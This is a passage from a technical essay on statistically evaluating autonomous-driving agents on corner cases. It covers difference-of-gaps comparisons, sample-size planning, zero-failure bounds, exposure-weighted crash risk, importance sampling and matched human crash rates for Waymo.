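The comparison between TOKEN and Agent-Driver is a difference of gaps. The two agents nearly tie on the full validation set, with errors of 0.67 metres for Agent-Driver and 0.68 for TOKEN. On the long-tail set, Tian and colleagues report errors of 1.26 metres for Agent-Driver and 0.78 for TOKEN. The difference of gaps is therefore −0.49 metres, a large advantage for TOKEN.

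But Agent-Driver's pooled figure looks like a copying error. Its displacement errors for the whole long-tail set (0.38, 1.31 and 2.93 metres at one, two and three seconds) are identical to its errors on the three-point turn in the paper's appendix, and both printed averages match too. Weighting Agent-Driver's errors on the three classes by their frame counts gives 0.94 metres instead of 1.26, which shrinks the difference of gaps to about −0.17 metres.

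TOKEN is still ahead in all three classes, but 14 scenes is a small sample. If each scene counts equally, a lead of 0.16 metres on the long-tail set would be statistically distinguishable from zero only if the difference between the agents had a standard deviation across scenes below about 0.28 metres. Readers can't check this without the results for each scene.

One of the five overtaking scenes may also have been in TOKEN's training data. The appendix lists frames 24 to 35 of scene-1065 in both the training and the evaluation split. This could be a typing error, because the frame ranges in the training list add up to 264 frames, while the text gives the total as 248. If TOKEN did train on those frames, it had an advantage on them over any agent that didn't.

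The paper's pooled collision rates don't match its rates for each class. Weighting the class rates by frames gives about 2.2% for PARA-Drive and 0.6% or 0.7% for TOKEN, depending on which table's overtaking rate is used, but the paper reports 0.51% and 0.35%. The abstract claims that displacement error fell by 27% and collision rate by 39% in long-tail scenarios, but the reported pooled results for TOKEN and PARA-Drive give reductions of 14% and 31%. Tian and colleagues kept both claims in the abstract of the version published in 2025.

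### RoCA's reuse of the set

*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three classes to test a new way of training agents. The method compares each scene with a learned set of typical situations and their matching paths, and trains the agent to stay close to the path this comparison suggests. The paper leaves out collision rates because they are "less statistically stable due to the small number of long-tail samples". That was sensible, although displacement error depends on the same 14 scenes.

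These are their displacement errors in metres for small versions of VAD and SparseDrive:

| | Full validation set | Setting off | Overtaking | Three-point turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.91 | 1.75 | 1.32 | 1.83 |
| VAD with RoCA training | 0.76 | 1.13 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| SparseDrive | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| SparseDrive with RoCA training | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

With the long-tail classes weighted by Tian and colleagues' frame counts, RoCA training lowers VAD's error by 15% on those classes and 16% on the full validation set. VAD improved on both, but it became no more robust as measured by the ratio of long-tail error to full-set error. SparseDrive's error falls by 16% on the long-tail classes and only 3% on the full set, which looks like a gain in robustness. However, more than half of that long-tail improvement comes from the eight scenes in which the car sets off after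 a stop.

The table in *RoCA* also has a row for TOKEN with the car's own speed and acceleration as inputs, but two of the errors in that row, 0.65 for setting off and 0.74 for overtaking, come from the version without these inputs. They are also averaged over all six steps, whereas the other long-tail figures from Tian and colleagues in the table are averages of the errors at one, two and three seconds. Averaged over those three times, the error on overtaking for TOKEN with these inputs was 0.55 metres. This is lower than the 0.63 for SparseDrive with RoCA training, although the table shows TOKEN behind.

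### Planning the number of scenes

Suppose agents A and B drive every scene in both sets, and each run counts as a failure or a success. If A's failure rate rises by 15 percentage points from the standard set to the corner-case set and B's rises by 23, the difference of gaps (A minus B) is −8 points.

| | Only A fails | Only B fails | Both fail | A's failure rate | B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
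| Standard set | 2% | 4% | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| Corner-case set | 7.5% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 20% | 30% |

For each scene, take A's result minus B's, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Scenes where both agents fail or both succeed give zero, so only disagreements add to the variance. If $a$ is the share of scenes where only A fails and $b$ the share where only B fails, the variance is $a + b - (a-b)^2$. That is 0.24 for the corner cases and about 0.06 for the standard set. The variance of the estimated difference of gaps, $\hat D$, is

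$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat D) = \frac{\sigma_C^2}{n_C} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{n_S},$$

where $\sigma_C^2$ and $\sigma_S^2$ are the two variances and $n_C$ and $n_S$ the numbers of independent scenes. To detect a true difference $\delta$ with 80% power, meaning in four out of five such experiments, at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs

$$(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \operatorname{Var}(\hat D) \le \delta^2 .$$

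With equal numbers of scenes and $\delta = 0.08$, this gives

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.24 + 0.06)}{0.08^2} \approx 368$$

scenes in each set, or 736 in total. The total is smallest when the numbers of scenes are in proportion to the standard deviations, here two to one. About 440 corner cases and 220 standard scenes are then enough, a total of about 660.

If each agent drove different scenes, the variances of their results would add, and the same test would need about 590 scenes per set for each agent. Running both agents on the same scenes is the easiest way to gain precision.

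The number of scenes needed grows with the inverse square of the difference to be detected. Detecting a 16-point difference takes 92 scenes in each set, and detecting a 4-point difference takes about 1,470. In *Fail2Drive*, HiP-AD lost 3.4 points less than TF++ on the changed routes. With the variances assumed here, confirming that difference would take about 2,000 routes of each kind, and the benchmark has 100. Running each route several times reduces simulator noise, but not the variation between routes.

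Using equal numbers of frames or scenes doesn't make a comparison fair. Averages from unequal sets are still unbiased, and the smaller set mainly limits the precision. With 14 corner-case scenes and any number of standard ones, the test could reliably detect a difference between the agents' gaps only if it were about 37 points or more. Cutting the standard set to 14 scenes as well would make the result less certain without removing any bias.

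On a small test set, the differences that reach statistical significance are also exaggerated. With 14 corner cases, the observed difference must exceed about 26 points to be significant. If the true difference is 8 points, every significant result overstates it by a factor of more than three.

Evaluators rarely know the variances in advance, but can estimate them from a pilot of perhaps 50 scenes per set. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, has a calculator for the number of test items needed at 80% power and a simulation for cases where two models tend to fail on the same items. The calculator compares two models on one set of items, so for a difference of gaps the evaluator has to add the variance from the second set, as above.

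### When no failures occur

Zero failures in $n$ independent scenes don't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible,

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. An agent with no failures in 300 scenes could still fail in up to 1% of similar ones.

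TOKEN and PARA-Drive had no collisions when setting off after a full stop. The 40 test frames come from only eight scenes, so the exact formula with $n = 8$ gives an upper limit of 31% on the share of such scenes with a collision. Treating the 240 waypoints (six per frame) as independent would wrongly lower the limit to 3/240, or 1.25%, under the rule of three. A version of TOKEN with extra training on synthetic turns had no collisions in the three-point turn, but this was a single scene ($n = 1$), so the upper limit is 95%.

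### Weighting by frame or by scene

An average over frames estimates the agent's error at a random moment, so a scene with 31 frames counts about six times as much as one with five. An average over scenes estimates the error in a random event. The average over scenes usually fits a claim about corner cases better, because a long overtaking manoeuvre isn't six times as important as setting off from a junction.

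Weighting scenes equally instead of frames changes the comparison between TOKEN and Agent-Driver only slightly. TOKEN's average error is lower by 0.16 metres when frames have equal weight, and by about 0.20 metres when scenes do, assuming that each overtaking scene has the average error of its class. Weighting by scene also makes better use of correlated data. At a correlation of 0.5, it gives TOKEN's long-tail set an effective size of about 25, compared with 16 when weighting by frame.

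In closed-loop tests, weighting by frame can distort the result, because the agent's behaviour determines how long a scene lasts. An agent that gets stuck behind a roadworks barrier produces hundreds of frames in which it hits nothing, and these lower its collision rate per frame.

### Many categories

Corner-case sets often have a dozen categories, and drawing conclusions about any one of them takes about as many scenes as a complete test. Few benchmarks have nearly that many. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has 44 scenarios with five routes each. The routes are kept to about 150 metres because the driving score multiplies penalties, which makes it erratic on long routes. Short routes reduce this noise, but with five routes, an agent's success rate on a scenario can only be a multiple of 20%.

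Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SteerVLA*, selected eleven classes from Bench2Drive that they considered long-tail, with five or ten routes in each and 80 in total. Their agent uses one vision-language model to write driving instructions and another to turn them into waypoints. They compared it with SimLingo:

| Class | Routes | SimLingo | SteerVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 10 | 62.66 | 96.50 |
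| Traffic accident | 10 | 68.91 | 86.33 |
| Blocked intersection | 5 | 76.86 | 100.00 |
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 10 | 100.00 | 95.00 |
| Seven other classes | 45 | 89.10 | 90.55 |
| All eleven | 80 | 83.87 | 91.91 |

SteerVLA leads SimLingo by 8.04 points on this subset and by 4.77 on the whole benchmark, which includes the subset. Removing the subset's 80 routes from the overall scores leaves averages of 87.1 for SimLingo and 90.0 for SteerVLA on the other 140, a lead of 2.9 points. The difference of gaps is therefore about 5 points in SteerVLA's favour.

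Construction zones, accidents and blocked intersections account for 98% of SteerVLA's lead on the subset, although they make up 25 of the 80 routes. The results support the claim that SteerVLA is better at getting past blocked lanes and junctions, but they are weaker evidence about rare events in general. If we treat the eleven classes as a sample of all the kinds of rare event an agent might meet, the 95% interval for its lead runs from about −2 to 18 points.

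The result for a single class can depend on one route. A 50-point change on one of ten routes would account for the five-point difference for jaywalking pedestrians. SteerVLA's perfect score at blocked intersections comes from only five routes, so by the formula for zero failures it could still make errors on up to 45% of similar routes. The temporal-logic study has the same problem with its four turning scenes, where the interval runs from 0 to 100 points.

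Testing many categories also produces false discoveries. If two agents are equally good in all eleven classes and the evaluator tests each class at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant difference is $1 - 0.95^{11}$, or 43%, assuming independent tests. For all 44 Bench2Drive scenarios, the chance is 90%.

*evalci* provides two standard corrections. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false discovery to 5%. It compares the smallest of the eleven p-values with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. It finds the largest rank $k$ at which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/11$, and counts the $k$ smallest p-values as discoveries. If the three smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.008 and 0.012, and the rest are above 0.1, Holm's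 method accepts only the first as a discovery, while Benjamini–Hochberg accepts all three.

The correction has to include every comparison the evaluator made, not only those in the final report. It also raises the number of scenes needed. By the earlier calculation, detecting an 8-point difference of gaps at Holm's strictest threshold for eleven classes takes about 630 scenes per set for each class, instead of 368. An evaluator who needs to use fewer scenes can choose one overall comparison before the test and use the category results only to suggest what to test next.

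### Training runs

Training the same agent twice from different random seeds produces two slightly different agents. A bootstrap over scenes measures the uncertainty about the particular agents being compared. It doesn't show whether one training method is better than the other, because a lucky training run can raise an agent's scores in every scene. Adding scenes doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from training.

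Suppose that an agent's gap varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run per method, training variation alone gives the difference between two methods' gaps a standard deviation of 4.2 points. In the example with 368 scenes per set, the choice of scenes adds a standard error of 2.9 points. The combined standard error is 5.1 points, which makes the 95% interval about ±10 points, and a true difference of 8 points would usually go undetected. Five training runs per method would narrow the interval to about ±7 points.

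Tian and colleagues removed half of the long-tail scenes from the training data and retrained PARA-Drive and TOKEN. PARA-Drive's long-tail error rose from 0.91 to 1.12 metres, and TOKEN's rose from 0.78 to 0.85. They describe this as evidence that TOKEN learns better from few examples. To separate that effect from chance, they would need to train each agent several times, both with and without the removed scenes.

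A buyer choosing between two finished agents for a car can ignore variation between training seeds, because the car will run the exact version tested. That variation matters again whenever a software update involves retraining.

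## Relate the two scores to risk on the road

The more robust of two agents can still crash more often, because corner cases make up so little of driving. To find out which agent is safer, the evaluator has to weight failures in each kind of scene by exposure, meaning how often that kind occurs, and by the harm a failure does:

$$R = \sum_k w_k\, p_k\, h_k .$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of all driving scenes of kind $k$, $p_k$ is the agent's failure rate in them, and $h_k$ is the average harm of a failure. The shares must add up to 1.

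Suppose that every failure does the same harm, that corner cases make up 0.03% of driving, as in the logs that Xu and colleagues mined, and that an agent fails 20% of them. Ten million scenes then include 3,000 corner cases and 600 corner-case failures. Their importance depends on the standard failure rate:

| Standard failure rate | Standard failures | Corner-case failures | Corner-case share of failures |
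|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100 | 600 | 86% |
| 0.006% | 600 | 600 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9,997 | 600 | 5.7% |

A standard test set of ordinary size is too small to distinguish these agents, because even the worst of them would get through 300 standard scenes without a failure 74% of the time.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, and use it to argue against testing only edge cases. Unusual conditions could still be riskier than ordinary ones. If they made up 1% of driving and 10% of crashes, the crash rate in them would be 11 times as high as elsewhere.

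The sum should also count only failures that are real crashes. Human drivers in Michigan have about 3 crashes per million miles (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*). At 30 mph, ten million scenes of 20 seconds cover 1.7 million miles, in which a human would crash about 5 times. If the 600 corner-case failures were all crashes, they alone would give the agent about 120 times the human crash rate. But many failures in open-loop tests are bad plans that the agent might correct half a second later.

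### How two agents can swap places

Suppose agent A fails 0.010% of standard scenes and 10% of corner cases, while agent B fails 0.005% of standard scenes and 20% of corner cases. A has the smaller gap, but which agent does less harm depends on the weights. The last two columns count failures per million scenes, with each corner-case failure multiplied by its relative harm.

| Corner-case exposure | Harm of a corner-case failure | A | B |
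|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | Same as a standard one | 130 | 110 |
| 0.1% | Same as a standard one | 200 | 250 |
| 0.03% | Three times as much | 190 | 230 |

Write $s$ for the standard failure rate, $c$ for the corner-case failure rate, $w$ for the exposure of corner cases and $h$ for their relative harm. The two agents are equally safe when

$$\frac{w\,h}{1-w} = \frac{s_A - s_B}{c_B - c_A} = \frac{0.00005}{0.1} = 0.0005 .$$

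If the harm is equal, the agents break even on risk at an exposure of 0.05%. An evaluator who is unsure of the weights can publish this break-even value and let readers judge whether exposure on real roads is above or below it.

Crash reports give some idea of severity. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 14% of crashes when the automated vehicle was stopped and 55% when it was travelling at 45 mph or more. The same measure would be a poor weight for pedestrians. Only 15% of pedestrian crashes were judged worth reporting, probably because companies also had to report very light contact.

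### Estimating exposure

To estimate exposure, evaluators run their selection rule over a large body of unselected driving and count the scenes it selects. The rule must be the same one that produced the test set. For the Waymo set, the right figure is the 0.03% left after human review, not the 0.1% from the automatic rules alone. The scenes that reviewers dropped were presumably easier, so combining the 0.1% with a failure rate from the remaining scenes would overstate the risk. In the example above, this mistake would also make A look safer than B.

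Logs often contain very few examples of any single hazard. A hazard that appears four times in 6.4 million miles has an estimated rate of 0.6 per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.6. Its contribution to the risk is therefore uncertain by a factor of about nine, even before adding the uncertainty from testing an agent. A hazard that never appears in those logs could still occur as often as about once every 2 million miles.

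The unit also matters, because 0.03% is a share of miles. If cars travel at half their usual speed in these situations, the share of driving time is about 0.06%. The mix of scenes in a corner-case set also differs from the mix on the road. Junctions, debris and pedestrians make up the largest shares of the Waymo set, which also includes a category of challenging scenes that people picked by hand. An average over the whole set weights each class by its share of the set, so each class needs its own estimate of exposure, meaning how often it occurs on the road. The logs may contain no examples of hazards that were created with an image editor.

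Exposure can also depend on how the agent drives. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car that stays in another driver's blind spot, which makes cut-ins more likely. A test that starts every agent at the moment of the cut-in gives no credit to an agent that would have dropped back earlier.

In June 2025, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 34505, a standard for evaluating test scenarios for systems that can drive without constant human supervision. The abstract of the standard, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), lists frequency, criticality and complexity as example criteria. The standard has a clause on prioritizing scenarios before the test, another on "exposure in reality" after the test, and an annex on sorting tests by several criteria.

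Priorities help a tester decide what to run first, but they can't replace the weights in the risk sum. Frequency corresponds to $w_k$, and criticality relates to how likely or harmful a failure is. Complexity has no term of its own because a complicated junction adds to the risk only if agents fail there more often, and the measured failure rate already includes that.

### Importance sampling

A test that draws scenes in their natural proportions spends nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Importance sampling instead runs hazardous scenes far too often and then scales their results down. If $P(x)$ is the probability of scene $x$ on the road and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimated crash rate from $n$ test scenes is

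$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,y_i ,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased as long as every scene that could end in a crash has some chance of appearing in the test.

Suppose half of 1,000 test scenes are corner cases, although these make up only 0.03% of driving. Each corner case then has a weight of 0.0003/0.5 = 0.0006, and each standard scene a weight of 0.9997/0.5 = 1.9994. If the agent crashes in 100 of the 500 corner cases and in no standard scene, the estimate is

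$$\hat R = \frac{100 \times 0.0006}{1000} = 0.00006 ,$$

or 6 crashes per 100,000 scenes. Random sampling would need about 2 million scenes to estimate the corner-case contribution as precisely. But a single crash in a standard scene would have added 0.002 to the estimate, 33 times as much as all 100 corner-case crashes together. Importance sampling only saves work on hazards that the tester knew to oversample. Any error in the exposure also carries straight through to the result.

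Feng and colleagues brought the method to wide attention in *Nature* in 2023. They trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, and reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

Liu, Feng and colleagues now use the method to test whole trips through simulated traffic. At each step, they multiply the probability that a human driver would make each possible manoeuvre by the chance that it would cause a crash, then add up the results for each nearby vehicle. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger. They make its dangerous manoeuvres more likely and let the other vehicles drive normally. A run's weight is the product, over all steps, of the probability of the challenger's manoeuvre in human driving divided by its probability in the test. If human drivers make a certain dangerous cut-in once in 10,000 opportunities and the test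 raises that to once in 10, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash.

The testers treat the agent as a black box, so they estimate the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver. The method should therefore be less efficient for an agent that fails where humans rarely do.

Two studies have applied this approach to Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. *TeraSim* (2025) reports 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate, from about 6,000 runs of Autoware's planning module with perfect information about its surroundings. Liu and colleagues report 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Much of the apparent improvement comes from the human rate used for comparison, which was 1.86 crashes per million miles in *TeraSim* and 3.00 in the later study. Even at the lower of its two rates, Autoware would crash about 100 times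 in 33,000 miles, so ordinary simulation would have been enough to measure its crash rate. An agent as safe as a human would need about 33 million miles to produce as many crashes.

In the later study, the simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the method includes adjusting the drivers' errors until the crashes match real statistics.

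The same study also ran Autoware through predefined scenarios, where it hit someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk in 79% of test cases. That figure can't go into the risk sum as it stands, because the testers left out trivial cases, sampled dangerous ones more densely and didn't reweight the results to correct for this.

### Crash rates from real roads

On real roads, hazards occur at their natural rate and injuries show how much harm the hazards do, so nobody has to estimate the weights. A fair comparison is difficult, though, because robotaxis drive in different places and at different times from the average person.

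Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, describe the correction that Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, uses. They divide driving into slices, such as a square kilometre of a city or a few hours of the day. If $\lambda_s$ is the human crash rate in slice $s$ and $m_s$ is the number of miles the robotaxis drove there, the matched human rate is

$$\lambda_{\text{matched}} = \frac{\sum_s m_s \lambda_s}{\sum_s m_s} .$$

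This is matching on a large scale. It adjusts the human miles to have the same mix of places and times as the robotaxi miles, rather than matching scenes one by one. Suppose humans have 1 crash per million miles by day and 4 at night, and do 1.5% of their driving at night, for an average of 1.05. A fleet that does 6% of its driving at night should be compared with a human rate of 1.18. If the fleet has 0.5 crashes per million miles, its rate is 52% below the unmatched human rate and 58% below the matched one.

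*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, is the latest peer-reviewed comparison to adjust for both place and time. It covers 127 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to September 2025.

| Crash outcome | Waymo's rate compared with matched human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | −82% | −77% to −88% |
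| Airbag deployed | −86% | −80% to −93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | −90% | −78% to −100% |

Matching raised the human rate by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would have been smaller, but still between 69% and 75%. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) estimates that 53% of the injury crashes its cars avoided would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. The second half of that period, from midnight to 4 a.m., accounts for only 1.5% of human miles.

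Waymo employees did this research, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. Teoh and colleagues at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that Waymo's police-reportable crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, based on 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study didn't adjust for time of day, which probably makes Waymo look worse than it should. The rate in Austin was 4% above the human rate, but the sample there was small.

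Matching can only use features recorded in the human data. Police reports often mention the weather, for example, but mileage data rarely show how many miles people drove in rain. Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare. In Waymo's newer figures, which cover 271 million miles and adjust only for location, its cars had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries where human drivers would have had 58.

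We can learn little about corner cases from crash data. If long-tail situations make up 0.03% of miles, the 127 million miles included about 38,000 miles of them, but nobody has published how many hazards the cars met or how many they handled well. The data do separate crashes by type. In the newer figures, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% below the human rate and rear-end crashes only 48% below. Teoh and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers do, but get hit from behind only 40% less often.

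Road data also can't yet show which of two companies' agents is safer, because only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report to the US regulator. But the mix doesn't measure how often a company's agents crash, since it would stay the same if crashes of every type doubled.

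### Hazards missing from the list

The risk sum leaves out hazards that nobody listed, so the total is too low and favours agents trained on the listed ones. Suppose unlisted hazards make up 0.01% of driving and an agent fails half of them. These hazards add 5 failures per 100,000 scenes, nearly as many as the 6 from the listed corner cases in the first example.

Existing lists of test scenarios leave out many of the crashes that happen on the road. Liu and colleagues chose 14 driving skills for their predefined scenarios, and the crash types these cover account for 63.3% of crashes reported in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021.

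One reply is to add a category for everything else and sample its scenes at random from driving that fits no listed hazard. The shares then add up to 1, and each unlisted hazard is weighted by how often it occurs. Such hazards rarely appear in a sample of practical size, so the category mostly gives an upper limit on the failure rate. With no failures in 3,000 random scenes, the rate could still be 0.1%, far more than the listed corner cases contribute.

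Evaluators can also use the logs to estimate how incomplete the list is. If $n_1$ kinds of hazard appear exactly once among $n$ recorded encounters, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is about $n_1/n$. With 40 such kinds in 1,000 encounters, about 4% of future encounters would be of kinds not yet recorded. The estimate depends on how finely people divide hazards into kinds, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds are.

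Simulated traffic without a fixed list of scenarios can produce combinations that nobody planned. Liu and colleagues used such a simulation to find that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed the fault. But a simulator can only combine what its makers put in. In the simulator they used, the dangerous events come from drivers who briefly overlook a neighbouring vehicle, so it won't produce a flock of birds or a collapsed road.

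On real roads, a hazard can cause a crash whether or not anyone has named it. In Waymo's newer figures, 3 injury crashes fell outside the named crash types, compared with 20 expected for human drivers. This is the best available evidence that unlisted hazards don't account for most of that fleet's risk, although an unfamiliar hazard can also cause a crash of a named type, such as a rear-end crash. The evidence applies only to the cities and conditions where the cars have driven, and an agent still in development has no such record.
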